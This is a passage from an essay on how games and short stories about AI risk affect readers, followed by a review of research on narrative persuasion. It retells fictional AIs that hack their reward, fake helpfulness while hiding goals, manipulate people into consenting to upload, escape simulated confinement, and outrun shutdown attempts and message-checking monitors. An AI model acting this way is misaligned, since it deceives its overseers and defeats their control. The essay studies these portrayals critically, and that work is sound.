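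Some players took away the lesson about AI. Business Insider presented the game as a reason to fear advanced AI and explained the philosophy behind it. Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* did much the same within days of the release. Many players probably found the game through articles like these, so they had read about Bostrom before they played. It is therefore hard to say how much they learned from the rules.

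By contrast, Emanuel Maiberg, also writing in Vice, is the clearest example of a player who spent hours doing what the AI does and learned nothing about AI from it. He was embarrassed by how much he enjoyed the game and couldn't tell what Lantz was trying to say with it. He compared himself to someone who watches *Apocalypse Now* to get excited about war. He had not finished the game when he wrote this, though, and suspected that the point was still to come.

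Other people drew lessons about different subjects. In How-To Geek's *A Clicker Game About Paperclips Changed How I Think About Gaming*, the lesson is about gaming. Pixel Poppers' *Capsule Review* recommends the game for teaching basic economics and game theory through play. GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* compares it to FinGame, a business simulation from a college finance course that had mostly taught the writer that such simulations are dull.

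Several critics thought the game was about capitalism. Rhizome called the paperclip story a horror story about accumulation and complained that Bostrom never examines the economic system that is producing AI. The game's rules support this reading. In the first stage, the player runs a business and wins by establishing a monopoly and bribing the supervisors. A company that pursues profit at any cost is also more familiar than a superintelligence. A young filmmaker, Alberto Roldán, found the game through a Facebook link and began writing a film script based on it. He wanted to put people back into the story and make the supervisors resemble rich technology executives who don't question what has made them rich. Jayson_Virissimo (2019) shared the New Yorker article about all this on LessWrong in *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips*. The post got three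 comments, including one that quoted the passage about Roldán and one that wondered about training AIs to play a different clicker.

LessWrong's users had known about paperclip maximizers for years, so they had little to learn from the game. The evidence suggests that the game gives players with no background a strong feeling of compulsion and a sense of enormous scale, and that they connect the feeling with whatever they already worry about, such as AI if they have just read an article on AI risk, or perhaps Twitter if they spend too long on it.

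### Where the rules leave the argument

Much alignment research is about how an AI comes to have one goal rather than another. A player of Lantz's game never sees that happen, because the goal is on the button from the start and can't change. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which retells the paperclip and King Midas stories, cites critics who doubt that such a literal-minded machine would be intelligent, but still considers badly specified goals a real problem. Rhizome's reviewer asked how likely such a capable AI would be to misunderstand what its creators meant.

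*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the common argument that an AI may know perfectly well what we wanted and still not do it, because it searches for whatever scores highest on the objective we actually gave it. *Universal Paperclips* doesn't help a player understand this problem, because its AI was told to make paperclips and makes them. The player never meets the programmers, so there is no way to tell whether they worded the instruction badly or their training method failed.

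Today's language models don't recommend behaving like Lantz's AI. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) described an AI with robot bodies and orders to make as many paperclips as possible, and asked models what it should do. The models chose making clips within reasonable limits over taking control of the world economy, even when told that humanity's survival depended on the bad answer. This is evidence against the crude idea, which a player could easily pick up from the game, that any AI will take any instruction to its literal extreme. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise says that powerful agents would have more sophisticated goals than making paperclips. *SciFi-Benchmark* goes too far in suggesting that its result may point to a problem with the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which minds are possible, and companies had trained these models to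 give sensible answers.

The AI in the game is also only as clever as the player, whereas the AI in the thought experiment is far cleverer than any human. The player can bring about world peace by accumulating enough in-game resources and clicking a button, without knowing how it could be achieved. The game therefore gives the player some sense of what it is like to pursue one goal at everyone else's expense, but not of what it is like to outthink humanity or to be on the losing side.

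Nobody in the game tries to stop the AI or change its goal. In the 2003 paper that gave Lantz his theme, Bostrom wrote that the AI would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal. Lantz's supervisors watch it buy out its rivals, accept its money and give it more processors. The player never has to hide anything from an inspector or prepare for an attempt to switch the AI off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* treats that preparation as central, because if we can think of switching the AI off, so can an AI that is smarter than us. It also warns that humans can't solve alignment by trial and error, because they might not survive the first serious error. The game does allow trial and error, since a player who gets stuck can buy a project called Quantum Temporal Reversion and start again.

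The only control problem in the game is between the AI and its probes. The AI has to trust them because they can do more with more freedom, which is also why humans trusted the AI, and some of the probes turn against it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans models a similar situation and finds that under certain designs, a paperclip AI might choose not to develop more powerful versions of itself, since it would have as much trouble controlling them as humans would have controlling it. The player of Lantz's game can't make that choice because the game never ends without self-replicating probes. The player has to accept that some probes will drift and then fight them.

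### Lantz on value drift and AI doom

Lantz later returned to the Drifters in his newsletter post *Tales from the Drift Wars*, where he calls the player the villain and says that humanity "basically goes down without a fight". He says the real opponents are the player's own offspring. He thinks that if the game has a hero, it is the Drifters, because they are different and keep changing while the player is stuck with one value forever. He adds that he didn't mean this as a moral claim. Games need conflict, and by then there was nobody else left to fight.

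The rest of the essay paraphrases a series of conversations in which the economist Robin Hanson argued with people who fear AI. Hanson thinks much of this fear is really fear of the future in general. Human values on family, religion, work and sex have changed enormously, and they would keep changing without AI. He expects AIs to inherit many of our values, because companies will be able to sell them only if they behave as though they share those values. When the AI researcher Katja Grace brings up the paperclip maximizer, he calls it a cartoonish extreme that no plausible process of selection would produce. He worries more that people will be so afraid of change that they forbid it, and that civilisation will stay in one solar system and slowly decay.

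Lantz finds this way of looking at the problem "extremely compelling", though he doesn't endorse every argument. His view is surprising because his game introduced perhaps two million people to the paperclip maximizer, and he is now recommending someone who thinks that scenario won't happen.

Hanson's opponents mostly dispute the comparison with past changes in human values. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value, says he would be more or less content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributes this to something humans share, perhaps because of their biology, that an AI needn't have. If he is right, we can't learn much from those past changes about what happens when the values belong to a machine. But if AIs will pick up their values from us much as children do, as Hanson says, the Drifters are a better guide to the future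 than the AI that made them.

Grace's own objection is about experience. A world where nothing happens except a number in a ledger getting bigger doesn't appeal to her, whatever the number measures. Hanson asks whether she would be horrified to learn that her own behaviour already came down to something similar, such as wanting status.

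## What do short stories about AI risk show their readers?

Like the designer of *Universal Paperclips*, writers struggle to convey what it is like to outthink humanity, since nobody can write down the thoughts of a mind much better than their own. But a story can put ordinary people in a situation where they would seem superintelligent to somebody who thinks more slowly.

### Half a billion years in three days

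*That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Yudkowsky, is set in a world much like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, the stars begin to change. Every second, a single star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the one-second intervals hold only for an observer on Earth. People record the changes as a string of ones and zeros. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when the string is 4,194,304 digits long.

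Almost every clever person alive starts working on the string. It seems to form a grid, and after some years two theories remain. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a program in which each cell repeatedly changes according to the states of its neighbours.

Ten years after the first grid, the stars start flickering again. The second grid looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted, but it is consistent with the objects in the picture having moved slightly, so physicists try to work out the laws that the objects obey. They revise their proposed laws after seeing the third grid. The fifth, sixth and seventh grids look almost exactly as they expect.

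Yudkowsky then interrupts the story to answer people he sometimes met who told him that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, because one more bit (a one or zero) can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But twenty perfectly used bits would be enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and the first grid alone has over four million bits. He compares trusting in the limit to facing a supernova in a flame-retardant jumpsuit because the supernova's power is finite. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

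When the story resumes, the people of Earth have become "we". Millennia have passed, and the picture shows creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach us the word "rock". We conclude that they aren't very bright and that our universe is a simulation running on their computer. We plan how to persuade them to let us out, and meanwhile we pretend to be stupid. After a million years they tell us how to answer. We talk them into giving us access to their internet, learn more from their physics papers than they did, and end up able to build things in their world. From their first attempts to talk to us, this takes half a billion years, or three of their days. Dividing one by the other gives the difference in speed:

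(500,000,000 × 365) / 3 ≈ 61 billion

| | Time on Earth | Time for the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of an alien clock | 1,900 years | 1 second |
| Gap between two grids | 10 years | 5 thousandths of a second |
| Wait for a way to answer | 1 million years | Nearly 9 minutes |
| From the first lesson to the escape | 500 million years | 3 days |

None of these people is superhuman. The best are as good as Einstein, and the rest of their advantage comes from numbers, patience and time. Readers can imagine a very large number of Einsteins with 1,900 years to think about each second, even if they can't imagine a machine far wiser than Einstein.

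The change to "we" makes the reader want the prisoners to escape. Yudkowsky doesn't describe what happens to the aliens afterwards, and a reader who has been hoping for the escape for several pages may not have wondered about it.

Yudkowsky also never says outright that humanity is the AI in the story, and some readers missed it. When the story first appeared on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before founding LessWrong, a commenter new to his work asked whether the Earth people were collectively the AI. Another had spent half the story wondering what the point was.

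In the 2014 LessWrong census, six of 1,503 respondents named *That Alien Message* as their favourite post, which put it among the most popular answers. Its page lists dozens of posts that link to it, some from late 2025. One of them investigates whether a superintelligence could work out general relativity from a falling apple. In 2024 the story became a video, *That Alien Message: The Animation*, with a script that Arthur Frost adapted and Yudkowsky reviewed. Most of this is evidence that people already on LessWrong liked the story, and it is hard to find anyone who changed careers because of it.

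### An AI that keeps its promise

*Friendship Is Optimal*, which a LessWrong user called Iceman published in 2012, has a much less obvious moral. It is fan fiction about *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, a children's animated series that unexpectedly attracted many adult fans. In the story, according to the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game to make money from those fans. The studio's chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. She builds an AI version of the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, whose only drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

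Celest-A.I. offers to upload people, which means moving their minds into the game's world, where they could live happily as ponies. It uploads them only if they agree.

Celest-A.I. pays close attention to what people care about, which is roughly what a careful designer would ask for. It doesn't take words too literally, as the machine or genie does in many stories about wishes. The trouble is that Hanna's instruction doesn't tell the AI to preserve human civilisation or to keep out of people's decisions. TV Tropes notes that Celest-A.I. knows so much about psychology, and is gaining so much influence over the outside world, that it could arrange events to make almost anyone agree to upload.

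A rule requiring consent protects people much less when the AI can choose the circumstances in which it asks. Suppose a widow declines to be uploaded because she would miss her friends. Without lying to her or threatening her, the AI can upload her friends first, each of whom has their own reasons to agree, and ask her again once they are gone. She then sincerely agrees.

Iceman's story works because life as a pony sounds rather nice. TV Tropes reports that some readers had to be told it was cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment. One fan thought it helped that ponies are such an odd thing to want, because readers can then see the paradise as somebody else's. If Iceman had offered readers their own favourite world, they might have stopped questioning it.

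Some people who read the story as hopeful have understood it. *Varieties of Doom*, a later essay on the ways AI could go badly, calls it quasi-utopian. One danger the essay describes is living alongside a machine that does everything better than you. Even if the machine is kind, other people might prefer its company to yours and leave you alone with your inferiority. Celest-A.I. solves this by designing a separate social circle for each person it uploads, though some people might object to an AI choosing their friends.

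The story was popular with fans of the series. Other people wrote sequels and spin-offs, and Iceman helped choose the stories for a printed anthology by fifteen authors. In one spin-off, *Always Say No* by Defoloce, most people have uploaded and civilisation has nearly collapsed. According to TV Tropes, its hero is Greg, a former soldier whom Celest-A.I. enlists to reach people who have decided to upload too.

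This looks a little like HPMOR's route, but it was far narrower, since hardly anyone in the 2014 census had come to LessWrong through any other fiction. LessWrong users also helped edit *Friendship Is Optimal*, so part of its audience was already on LessWrong before the story existed.

### The links behind the technobabble

Gwern Branwen, who publishes long, heavily sourced essays on his website, has read a lot of pony fiction. In *MLP*, his essay on *My Little Pony*, he calls *Friendship Is Optimal* perhaps the most unexpected of the stories that reached him. He published his own AI story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, in March 2022. The title refers to Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that kept offering help in old versions of Microsoft Office.

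A researcher at a company called MoogleBook needs one more experiment to satisfy a fussy reviewer. Larger runs require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, so he keeps this one small enough to avoid both, starts it, and goes out drinking. At three in the morning, while nobody is watching the logs, the program suddenly becomes much more capable.

The researcher has trained the AI to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. It realises that the reward is only a piece of software, and that it can get the most by taking control of the computers, setting the number higher and making sure nobody can ever interfere. It knows that people would call this cheating and doesn't care. Unlike the goal in *Universal Paperclips*, this goal comes from the training itself, because the reward was only a stand-in for what the researcher wanted.

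The AI has also read about an evil AI called Clippy on an old website. It begins to suspect that it is Clippy, then takes its own suspicious behaviour as further evidence.

In his opening note, Gwern invites readers to imagine a very fast takeover that uses only effects researchers already knew about in 2022. To support this, he links to published papers and other sources throughout the story, but hides the links until the reader reaches the end. On his website, the story therefore looks at first like ordinary science fiction, full of what sounds like invented jargon. Readers who scroll back up after the links appear can see that a phrase they took for nonsense leads to a real paper. Hovering over a link brings up a summary, and a separate annotated bibliography serves people who want to read the sources without the plot.

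Hiding the links at first lets readers dismiss the story's details and then discover how many of them were real. If the links showed from the start, the story would look like a survey article with jokes in it, and many people would stop reading. One LessWrong reader described the effect of so many links as mild existential terror.

One LessWrong commenter called the links in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* a Gish gallop, a debating trick in which a speaker makes more weak arguments than anyone has time to answer. Another replied that a Gish gallop consists of unrelated arguments, whereas Gwern was supporting each step of a single argument.

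A user called LGS gave an example of a link that didn't support its sentence. Gwern had cited MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as evidence that a neural network can learn "implicit tree search", which means looking several moves ahead without being programmed to. LGS pointed out that MuZero's programmers did build that ability in. Another user, nostalgebraist, answered that MuZero's network is trained to predict what the built-in search will recommend, so it may have learned to do some searching by itself. LGS agreed that this was possible but said the MuZero paper didn't show it.

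They didn't settle the matter, but readers of a science fiction story can't usually have this argument. The links let readers check individual sentences but help less with the plot as a whole. A commenter who already knew many of the papers read the opening several times and still couldn't work out what sort of program the researcher was running.

The story's humour matters as much as its links. The researcher repeatedly appears in brackets, asleep, hung over, pleased that a conference has accepted his paper, or annoyed with somebody on Twitter, while the main text describes the end of his world. The narrator assures us at length that the AI isn't conscious and only fake-plans and fake-learns, then adds that the deaths are real. The story is told under headings from "1 Second" to "1 Month", and the three headings after that, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have nothing under them.

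LessWrong holds an annual vote on which older posts have lasted best. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists Gwern's story seventh, in a year with 5,330 posts. The six posts ranked above it are all nonfiction.

Iceman also commented, arguing with mock solemnity that the world should worry less about Clippy, because hardly anybody would build an AI to make paperclips but plenty of people would like to build Celest-A.I. Ten years after Iceman wrote the story as horror, some readers had come to see the future it describes as better than they could reasonably hope for. One replied that Celest-A.I. would be "a relatively good outcome as possibilities go" and doubted that the most likely future was as good.

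### Inside the companies

Gwern set his story in "A.D. 20XX", while Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) begins in early 2025, when he published it. According to *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, a podcast interview by The Trajectory, Clymer is a safety researcher at Redwood Research and used to work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

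In one short story, a company trains an AI called U3 by having it improve itself, and U3 soon takes over most of the company's research. Some people worry that they can no longer follow its thinking, but the work continues because rival companies and countries are close behind. Meanwhile, U3 has developed goals of its own. It keeps behaving helpfully because it would lose its chance to pursue them if anyone found out. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. It is difficult to test for because an AI that is pretending to be helpful will give the same answers as one that really is, until the pretence is no longer useful.

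The near date makes the danger harder to put out of mind than in a story set in "20XX", because Clymer's readers had plans for the next two years. *AI 2027*, a longer scenario published two months later, also makes the danger feel close in this way. Such stories go out of date quickly, and by late 2026 a reader could compare most of Clymer's two years with what had happened.

One critic thinks realistic stories about a scheming AI taking over resemble Hollywood films about evil robots, so readers may come away thinking that the danger is a machine with wicked ambitions. In the critic's view, the paperclip maximizer avoids this problem because making paperclips is such a silly goal that nobody can blame the disaster on wickedness, and a listener has to think about how an AI gets its goals.

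*The Company Man*, which Tomás B. published on LessWrong in September 2025, has hardly any technical plot. Its unnamed narrator works in San Francisco on the algorithm of an addictive short-video app and copes by pretending to himself that he is a corporate psychopath. The company then promotes him to The Project, a team of about a dozen people building an AI that will build better AIs.

Everybody at The Project has a reason for helping. Krishna, a brilliant researcher, wants to create the most intelligent being that physics allows and marry her. Arden Vox, the chief executive, started The Project because Nick Bostrom's writing about AI frightened him. He lost his fear on a drug retreat in Peru and now believes the machine will awaken the one mind that we are all part of. The narrator expects the AI to kill everyone, but he owns shares, and there is a small chance that it will give the shareholders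 some galaxies.

Esther, whom the narrator loves, expects disaster too. She joined so that one sane person would be in the room when the important moment came. To earn her place, she worked hard on the video app and never complained about what it did to children. The narrator warns her that the moment may never come, and suggests she go to Google or Anthropic, which at least make a show of caring about safety. She is delighted, because that means she can have more impact where she is.

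The narrator notices that the AI has given itself another department's computers. He has secretly written a script that may be able to shut everything down, and he types the command and leaves Esther to press enter. Vox swears at her and tells her not to. Her hand stops, and the power goes out before it moves again. "I was so used to doing what I was told," she says afterwards.

Staying inside until it matters isn't a stupid plan, and people at real AI companies have given similar reasons for being there. The scene shows a specific problem with the plan that is hard to feel when stated as a general point. Esther had accepted something like heroic responsibility for the outcome. But by the time a senior colleague shouted at her, the years of keeping quiet that had protected her position had also trained her to obey.

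No LessWrong post from 2025 has a higher score than this story, but some readers hated it. One felt disgust from beginning to end, said they had learned nothing, and asked what everyone else saw in it. Ben Pace replied that he had heard people mention types like the person on the inside and the person who has meditated away their doubts, but only in passing, and that it was informative to see them described in detail. Another commenter, who used to work with people at OpenAI and Anthropic, would have liked to send them the story if it had opened with a note admitting that it was an unfair caricature, like *Dr. Strangelove*.

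*Beware of Well Written Posts*, a reply by a reader who was captivated at first, calls Pace's view mostly wrong and potentially dangerous. It argues that good writing makes claims feel true whether or not they are, and that none of the characters would help anyone understand Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. The point about the characters is probably right for Vox, who is a caricature, but less convincing for Esther. A commenter on the reply thought that Tomás B. was more interested in ordinary employees than in chief executives.

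The story may not have changed any of those employees' minds. One commenter wrote a short continuation in which the narrator and Esther read *The Company Man* at work. Esther wonders whether they are the bad guys. The narrator reminds her that they are in the room, unlike almost everyone else, and they both go back to tuning their AI.

### An older story about a computer that keeps growing

Gwern's page lists earlier fiction about AI growing very powerful, including Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956). Gwern also borrows that title for the moment when his AI asks itself whether it would like help taking over the world. Asimov can't have been trying to recruit readers into alignment research, because the field didn't exist yet.

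In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question," two slightly drunk technicians ask a giant computer whether anyone could ever reverse the running down of the universe. It replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Their descendants ask its successors the same question as humanity spreads through the galaxy and then gives up its bodies. Each computer is far more powerful than the last but gives the same reply. After the stars have gone out and the remaining human minds have merged with the machine, it keeps thinking until it has the answer. Nobody is left to tell, so it demonstrates the answer by saying "Let there be light."

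In Asimov's "The Last Question", much as in the later stories by Yudkowsky and Gwern, a machine improves until no human can understand it, takes charge of everything, and absorbs the human race. But the effect is grand and rather comforting, because the computer's only goal is to answer the question. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, would have undermined that comfort. Yudkowsky and Gwern needed readers who had already started to wonder what other goals such a machine might have.

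### Who tells it, how fast, and who could have stopped it

The more recent stories spend less time inside the AI's head. *That Alien Message* puts the reader on the side of the fast thinkers. Gwern follows the AI in the main text and puts the human's part in brackets. *The Company Man* never shows the AI's thoughts, and readers see only a log entry, a power cut, and a phone call in which the AI starts giving orders to Vox. In 2008 hardly anyone was trying to build such an AI, so a writer had to explain what it could do. By 2025 several companies were openly trying, and it had become more interesting to ask what their employees were thinking.

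The build-up has also slowed. Yudkowsky's humans think 61 billion times as fast as the aliens. At one stage, the copies of Gwern's AI together gain about 32 years of experience every second, and the whole takeover lasts roughly a month. In Clymer's story, the build-up takes two years. In *The Company Man*, the team trains its AI for about three months and checks the logs every morning, but the AI uses another department's computers for six hours before anyone notices. A slower build-up gives the humans more chances to stop the AI, so they are more to blame when they miss them.

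The characters always miss their chances to stop the AI, though for different reasons. The narrator of *The Company Man* tells Esther that pressing the key wouldn't have worked anyway, but he is trying to comfort her, and earlier he had thought that it might. In Gwern's story, the government has a much larger AI, which its builders made safe by splitting it into small parts and having people check the messages between them. These precautions also make it too slow to help. When it detects the danger, it sends its managers the summary "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They have no authority to push buttons, but they can check for a false alarm, so they order a second run and begin checking the messages again.

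In *Friendship Is Optimal*, anybody can refuse, but a refusal protects only one person. Hanna had a real choice when she wrote the AI's goal, but at that point she was a games developer with a contract to fulfil. The MoogleBook researcher chose whether to keep his experiment under the reporting limit, and Esther chose whether to take a better job. None of them would have recognised these as the decisions that mattered.

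In one story, aliens own the computer that a group of creatures lives inside, and for three days they could easily switch it off. They don't, because the creatures have only just learned to say "rock" and seem rather slow.

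## What can stories and games convey that arguments cannot?

Nearly every idea in these stories and games, from positive bias to the paperclip maximizer, also exists as an essay or a paper, sometimes by the same person. The stories and games clearly reached people the essays didn't, but it is harder to say whether they also conveyed anything to those people that an essay couldn't have.

People who think so usually have one of four things in mind.

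Stories can make an abstract possibility vivid. A reader may agree that employees would miss their chance to stop a dangerous AI, yet feel nothing until they read about Esther's hand stopping above the enter key. An essay can do some of this with a detailed example, but the example becomes more like a story as it gains characters and events, so the difference between the two forms is one of degree.

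Stories and games can also give people practice in pursuing a goal that no human has. Yudkowsky tries to do this by argument, asking readers to imagine an alien who pays for paperclips, but they make perhaps one or two imaginary plans. A player of *Universal Paperclips* makes hundreds of decisions to produce more paperclips. Arguments are weakest at teaching this kind of skill, because people rarely get good at something by reading about it.

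A character can give readers a role to imitate. An argument can establish that somebody ought to work on AI risk without showing how that person would talk to a sceptical teacher or what they would do after a failure. HPMOR shows both many times. True stories, such as a good biography or the story of the shipping clerk E. D. Morel, can do this too, so the advantage isn't specific to fiction.

The remaining claim is that a story holds people's attention long enough for them to absorb a difficult idea. This adds nothing to the idea, and an argument would work just as well for anyone who read all of it, but most people wouldn't read that far.

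### Getting lost in a story

Psychologists call being absorbed in a story "narrative transportation". In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) measured it by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", from 1 to 7. They then ran four experiments to see whether absorbed readers came away with different beliefs.

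In the first, 97 students read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Afterwards they said how common they thought stabbings were and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. The story contains no argument about either question, but the more absorbed half of the students thought violence was more common, scoring 11.35 on an index of two questions with eight options each, against 10.26 for the others. They also wanted tighter restrictions on patients, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

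Green and Brock asked another 50 students for their opinions several weeks before they read the story. Those opinions didn't predict how absorbed the students became, which suggests that the story wasn't simply more gripping to people who already thought malls were dangerous. As a better test, the researchers tried to change how absorbed people were. They told some readers to hunt for words that would be too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old, which should have kept them out of the story. At first this barely worked, and several students reported that they had tried to look for hard words but got caught up in the murder.

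It worked in the fourth experiment, which used a gentler story about a starving boy and his dog on an iceberg, neither of whom can bring himself to eat the other. Readers rated how much they agreed with statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Absorption (15 to 105) | Agreement with the story's values (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No story, or an irrelevant one | Not applicable | 4.50 |
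| Read while hunting for hard words | 58.97 | 4.65 |
| Read normally | 63.81 | 4.86 |

The normal readers ended up 0.21 points above the word hunters, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The effect is modest and not entirely secure, because the difference in beliefs was no longer significant when Green and Brock allowed for how many of the story's facts each reader remembered. It remained significant when they used another measure of comprehension.

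They also told some students they were reading a news report or a historical account, and others that it was a short story. In one experiment, a third group heard that the murder was a doctor's dream. These labels mostly didn't affect how absorbed the students were or what they believed afterwards. In another test, readers went back through the murder story and circled anything that seemed false. The less absorbed readers circled about ten things on average, and the more absorbed ones about four.

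Readers are unlikely to dismiss the psychology in HPMOR just because the story has wizards in it. Unfortunately, they also seem unlikely to dismiss a story's psychology when it is wrong.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether a story can make readers believe false claims. In their story about a kidnapping, the characters make 16 claims about the real world in passing. Eight are true and eight are false, including one that exercise weakens your heart and lungs. Of the 81 participants, 58 read this story and 23 read an unrelated one. Half of the participants answered questions immediately and the rest two weeks later, on a nine-point scale. Readers of the kidnapping story were 0.34 points closer to the false claims than readers of the unrelated story when they answered immediately, and 0.61 points closer when they answered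 after two weeks.

Appel and Richter call this a sleeper effect. They argue that people remember the claim for longer than they remember that it came from a story, so they stop discounting it as fiction.

That would be an unusual advantage for fiction, since the effects of most persuasive messages fade. But the immediate and delayed answers came from different people, about 29 in each group. The gap between true and false claims widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, which was statistically significant. The shift towards the false claims alone grew by 0.27 points, only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could quite easily have produced it. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, among studies that question the same people more than once, almost all that measure both short- and long-term effects show a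 decline. It is reasonable to think that a story can still influence people weeks later, but not that its influence normally grows.

Readers also differ in how readily they become absorbed. In their review of the research, Green and Appel (2024) attribute this to the reader's personality, the text and the circumstances. A reader who couldn't stand Harry by chapter 5 was probably never absorbed in the relevant sense, so these experiments give no reason to expect that the book changed that reader's mind.

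### Compared with what?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that people who had encountered a story moved towards it on every outcome they examined. The correlations were .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, although the figure for behaviour rests on only five comparisons. A correlation of .17 means that exposure to the story accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. To compare these figures with other studies, we can convert a correlation *r* into a difference between two equal groups, in standard deviations:

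d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For beliefs this gives 0.35, a small to medium effect.

However, Braddock and Dillard compared people who got a story with people who didn't. Their result therefore shows that stories persuade, but not that they persuade better than arguments. Someone who has just watched a drama about skin cancer will probably be keener on sunscreen than someone who has watched nothing, but a leaflet might have worked as well or better.

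Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, combined the results of experiments that compared stories with statistics in health campaigns. Statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on intentions. Zebregs and colleagues suggest that beliefs and attitudes depend mostly on thinking, while intentions have more to do with feelings, which stories affect.

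This fits the history of HPMOR surprisingly well, since agreeing with MIRI rarely led LessWrong's users to work on AI. If stories are better at making people intend to act than at convincing them, a speech about heroic responsibility could have supplied the missing intention. But a health campaign asks people to do something quick and familiar, such as booking a test. Statistics are also a poor stand-in for the case about AI risk, which is mostly reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

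*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, found that anecdotes affect beliefs more than statistics do when people are emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or one that affects them personally, and that statistics have more effect otherwise. An AI that kills everyone is about as severe as threats get, but to most people in 2010 it seemed remote and rather silly, so it isn't clear whether stories or statistics would have affected their beliefs more.

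Climate change is a closer comparison than a medical test, because it is slow, large and hard to picture. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* that stories made people see environmental risks as greater and made them more willing to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances. Longer messages also changed behaviour more than short ones, though none can have been nearly as long as HPMOR.

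The recent meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues combines 77 experiments, with 24,380 participants, on stories in film, television and audio. It covers both kinds of comparison. The comparison group got no message or an irrelevant one in 63 experiments, and equivalent content without a story in the other 14. The table gives the differences between groups, measured in standard deviations, with Braddock and Dillard's correlations converted by the formula above.

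| Source | What the story competed with | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | No story | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message, or an irrelevant one | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Equivalent content without a story | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

None of the figures in the bottom row is statistically distinguishable from zero. The figure for attitudes is large, but its confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 1.43, too wide to show whether stories help or hurt. Over all outcomes, stories had an advantage of 0.231 over the same content in another form, with an interval from −0.133 to 0.595. Their advantage over no message was almost the same, at 0.236. Fourteen experiments are probably too few to give a reliable answer, since these two results, taken literally, would mean that presenting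 the content without a story has almost no effect, which is hard to believe.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people want to watch them. Participants in several experiments enjoyed the story more than the lecture, but none of the experiments that compared the two let people decline, as they can in ordinary life. If a story and an essay are equally persuasive, and ten times as many people finish the story, the story persuades ten times as many people. By this account, holding attention is the most important of the four claims, even though it is the one that an argument could match in principle.

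Stories designed to persuade had an average effect of 0.233, and stories made as entertainment had one of 0.241. So there is no sign that trying to persuade makes a story less persuasive, although researchers tested the two types on different subjects and often in different settings. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which combined 25 studies, is less encouraging for HPMOR. It found a very small effect overall (a correlation of .063) and no significant effect for stories in print. HPMOR is print too, but people chose to read it and spent months on it, whereas participants in an experiment typically read a few pages because a researcher asked them to.

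How far these findings apply to AI is a matter of judgement. Most of the stories in these experiments were about health or prejudice, and Rahmani and colleagues included only work published up to 2020, before most people had talked to a chatbot. Someone who changes their mind about people with HIV after watching a television drama has met such people or could meet them, but nobody has met a superintelligence, so readers of an AI story have less experience to compare it with. That might make them easier to persuade, or make the subject easier to forget.

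### When the player is in control

The evidence is mixed on whether games are good at giving people someone else's point of view. They ought to be, because the player has to act on that point of view.

*Spent* is an online game in which the player tries to get through a month on very little money. Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, compared people who played it with people who played an unrelated game and people who only watched others play *Spent*. In their first study, playing *Spent* did not improve attitudes towards the poor. *Playing below the poverty line* reports that watching it increased empathy and support for government programmes against poverty.

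One explanation is that giving players control undercut the lesson. The designers wanted to show that poor people often have no good options. But a player always has a button to press, and whether the money lasts seems to depend on which buttons they press. Players might naturally conclude that poor people could manage if they chose more carefully. An observer, who can't choose anything, sees only one bad situation after another.

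A later experiment with the same game, reported in *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation*, got a different result. People who had played *Spent* supported policies to help the poor more strongly than a control group did and gave marginally more to charity, but they were less likely to sign an online petition for a higher minimum wage. Players who found the simulation more realistic felt more empathy.

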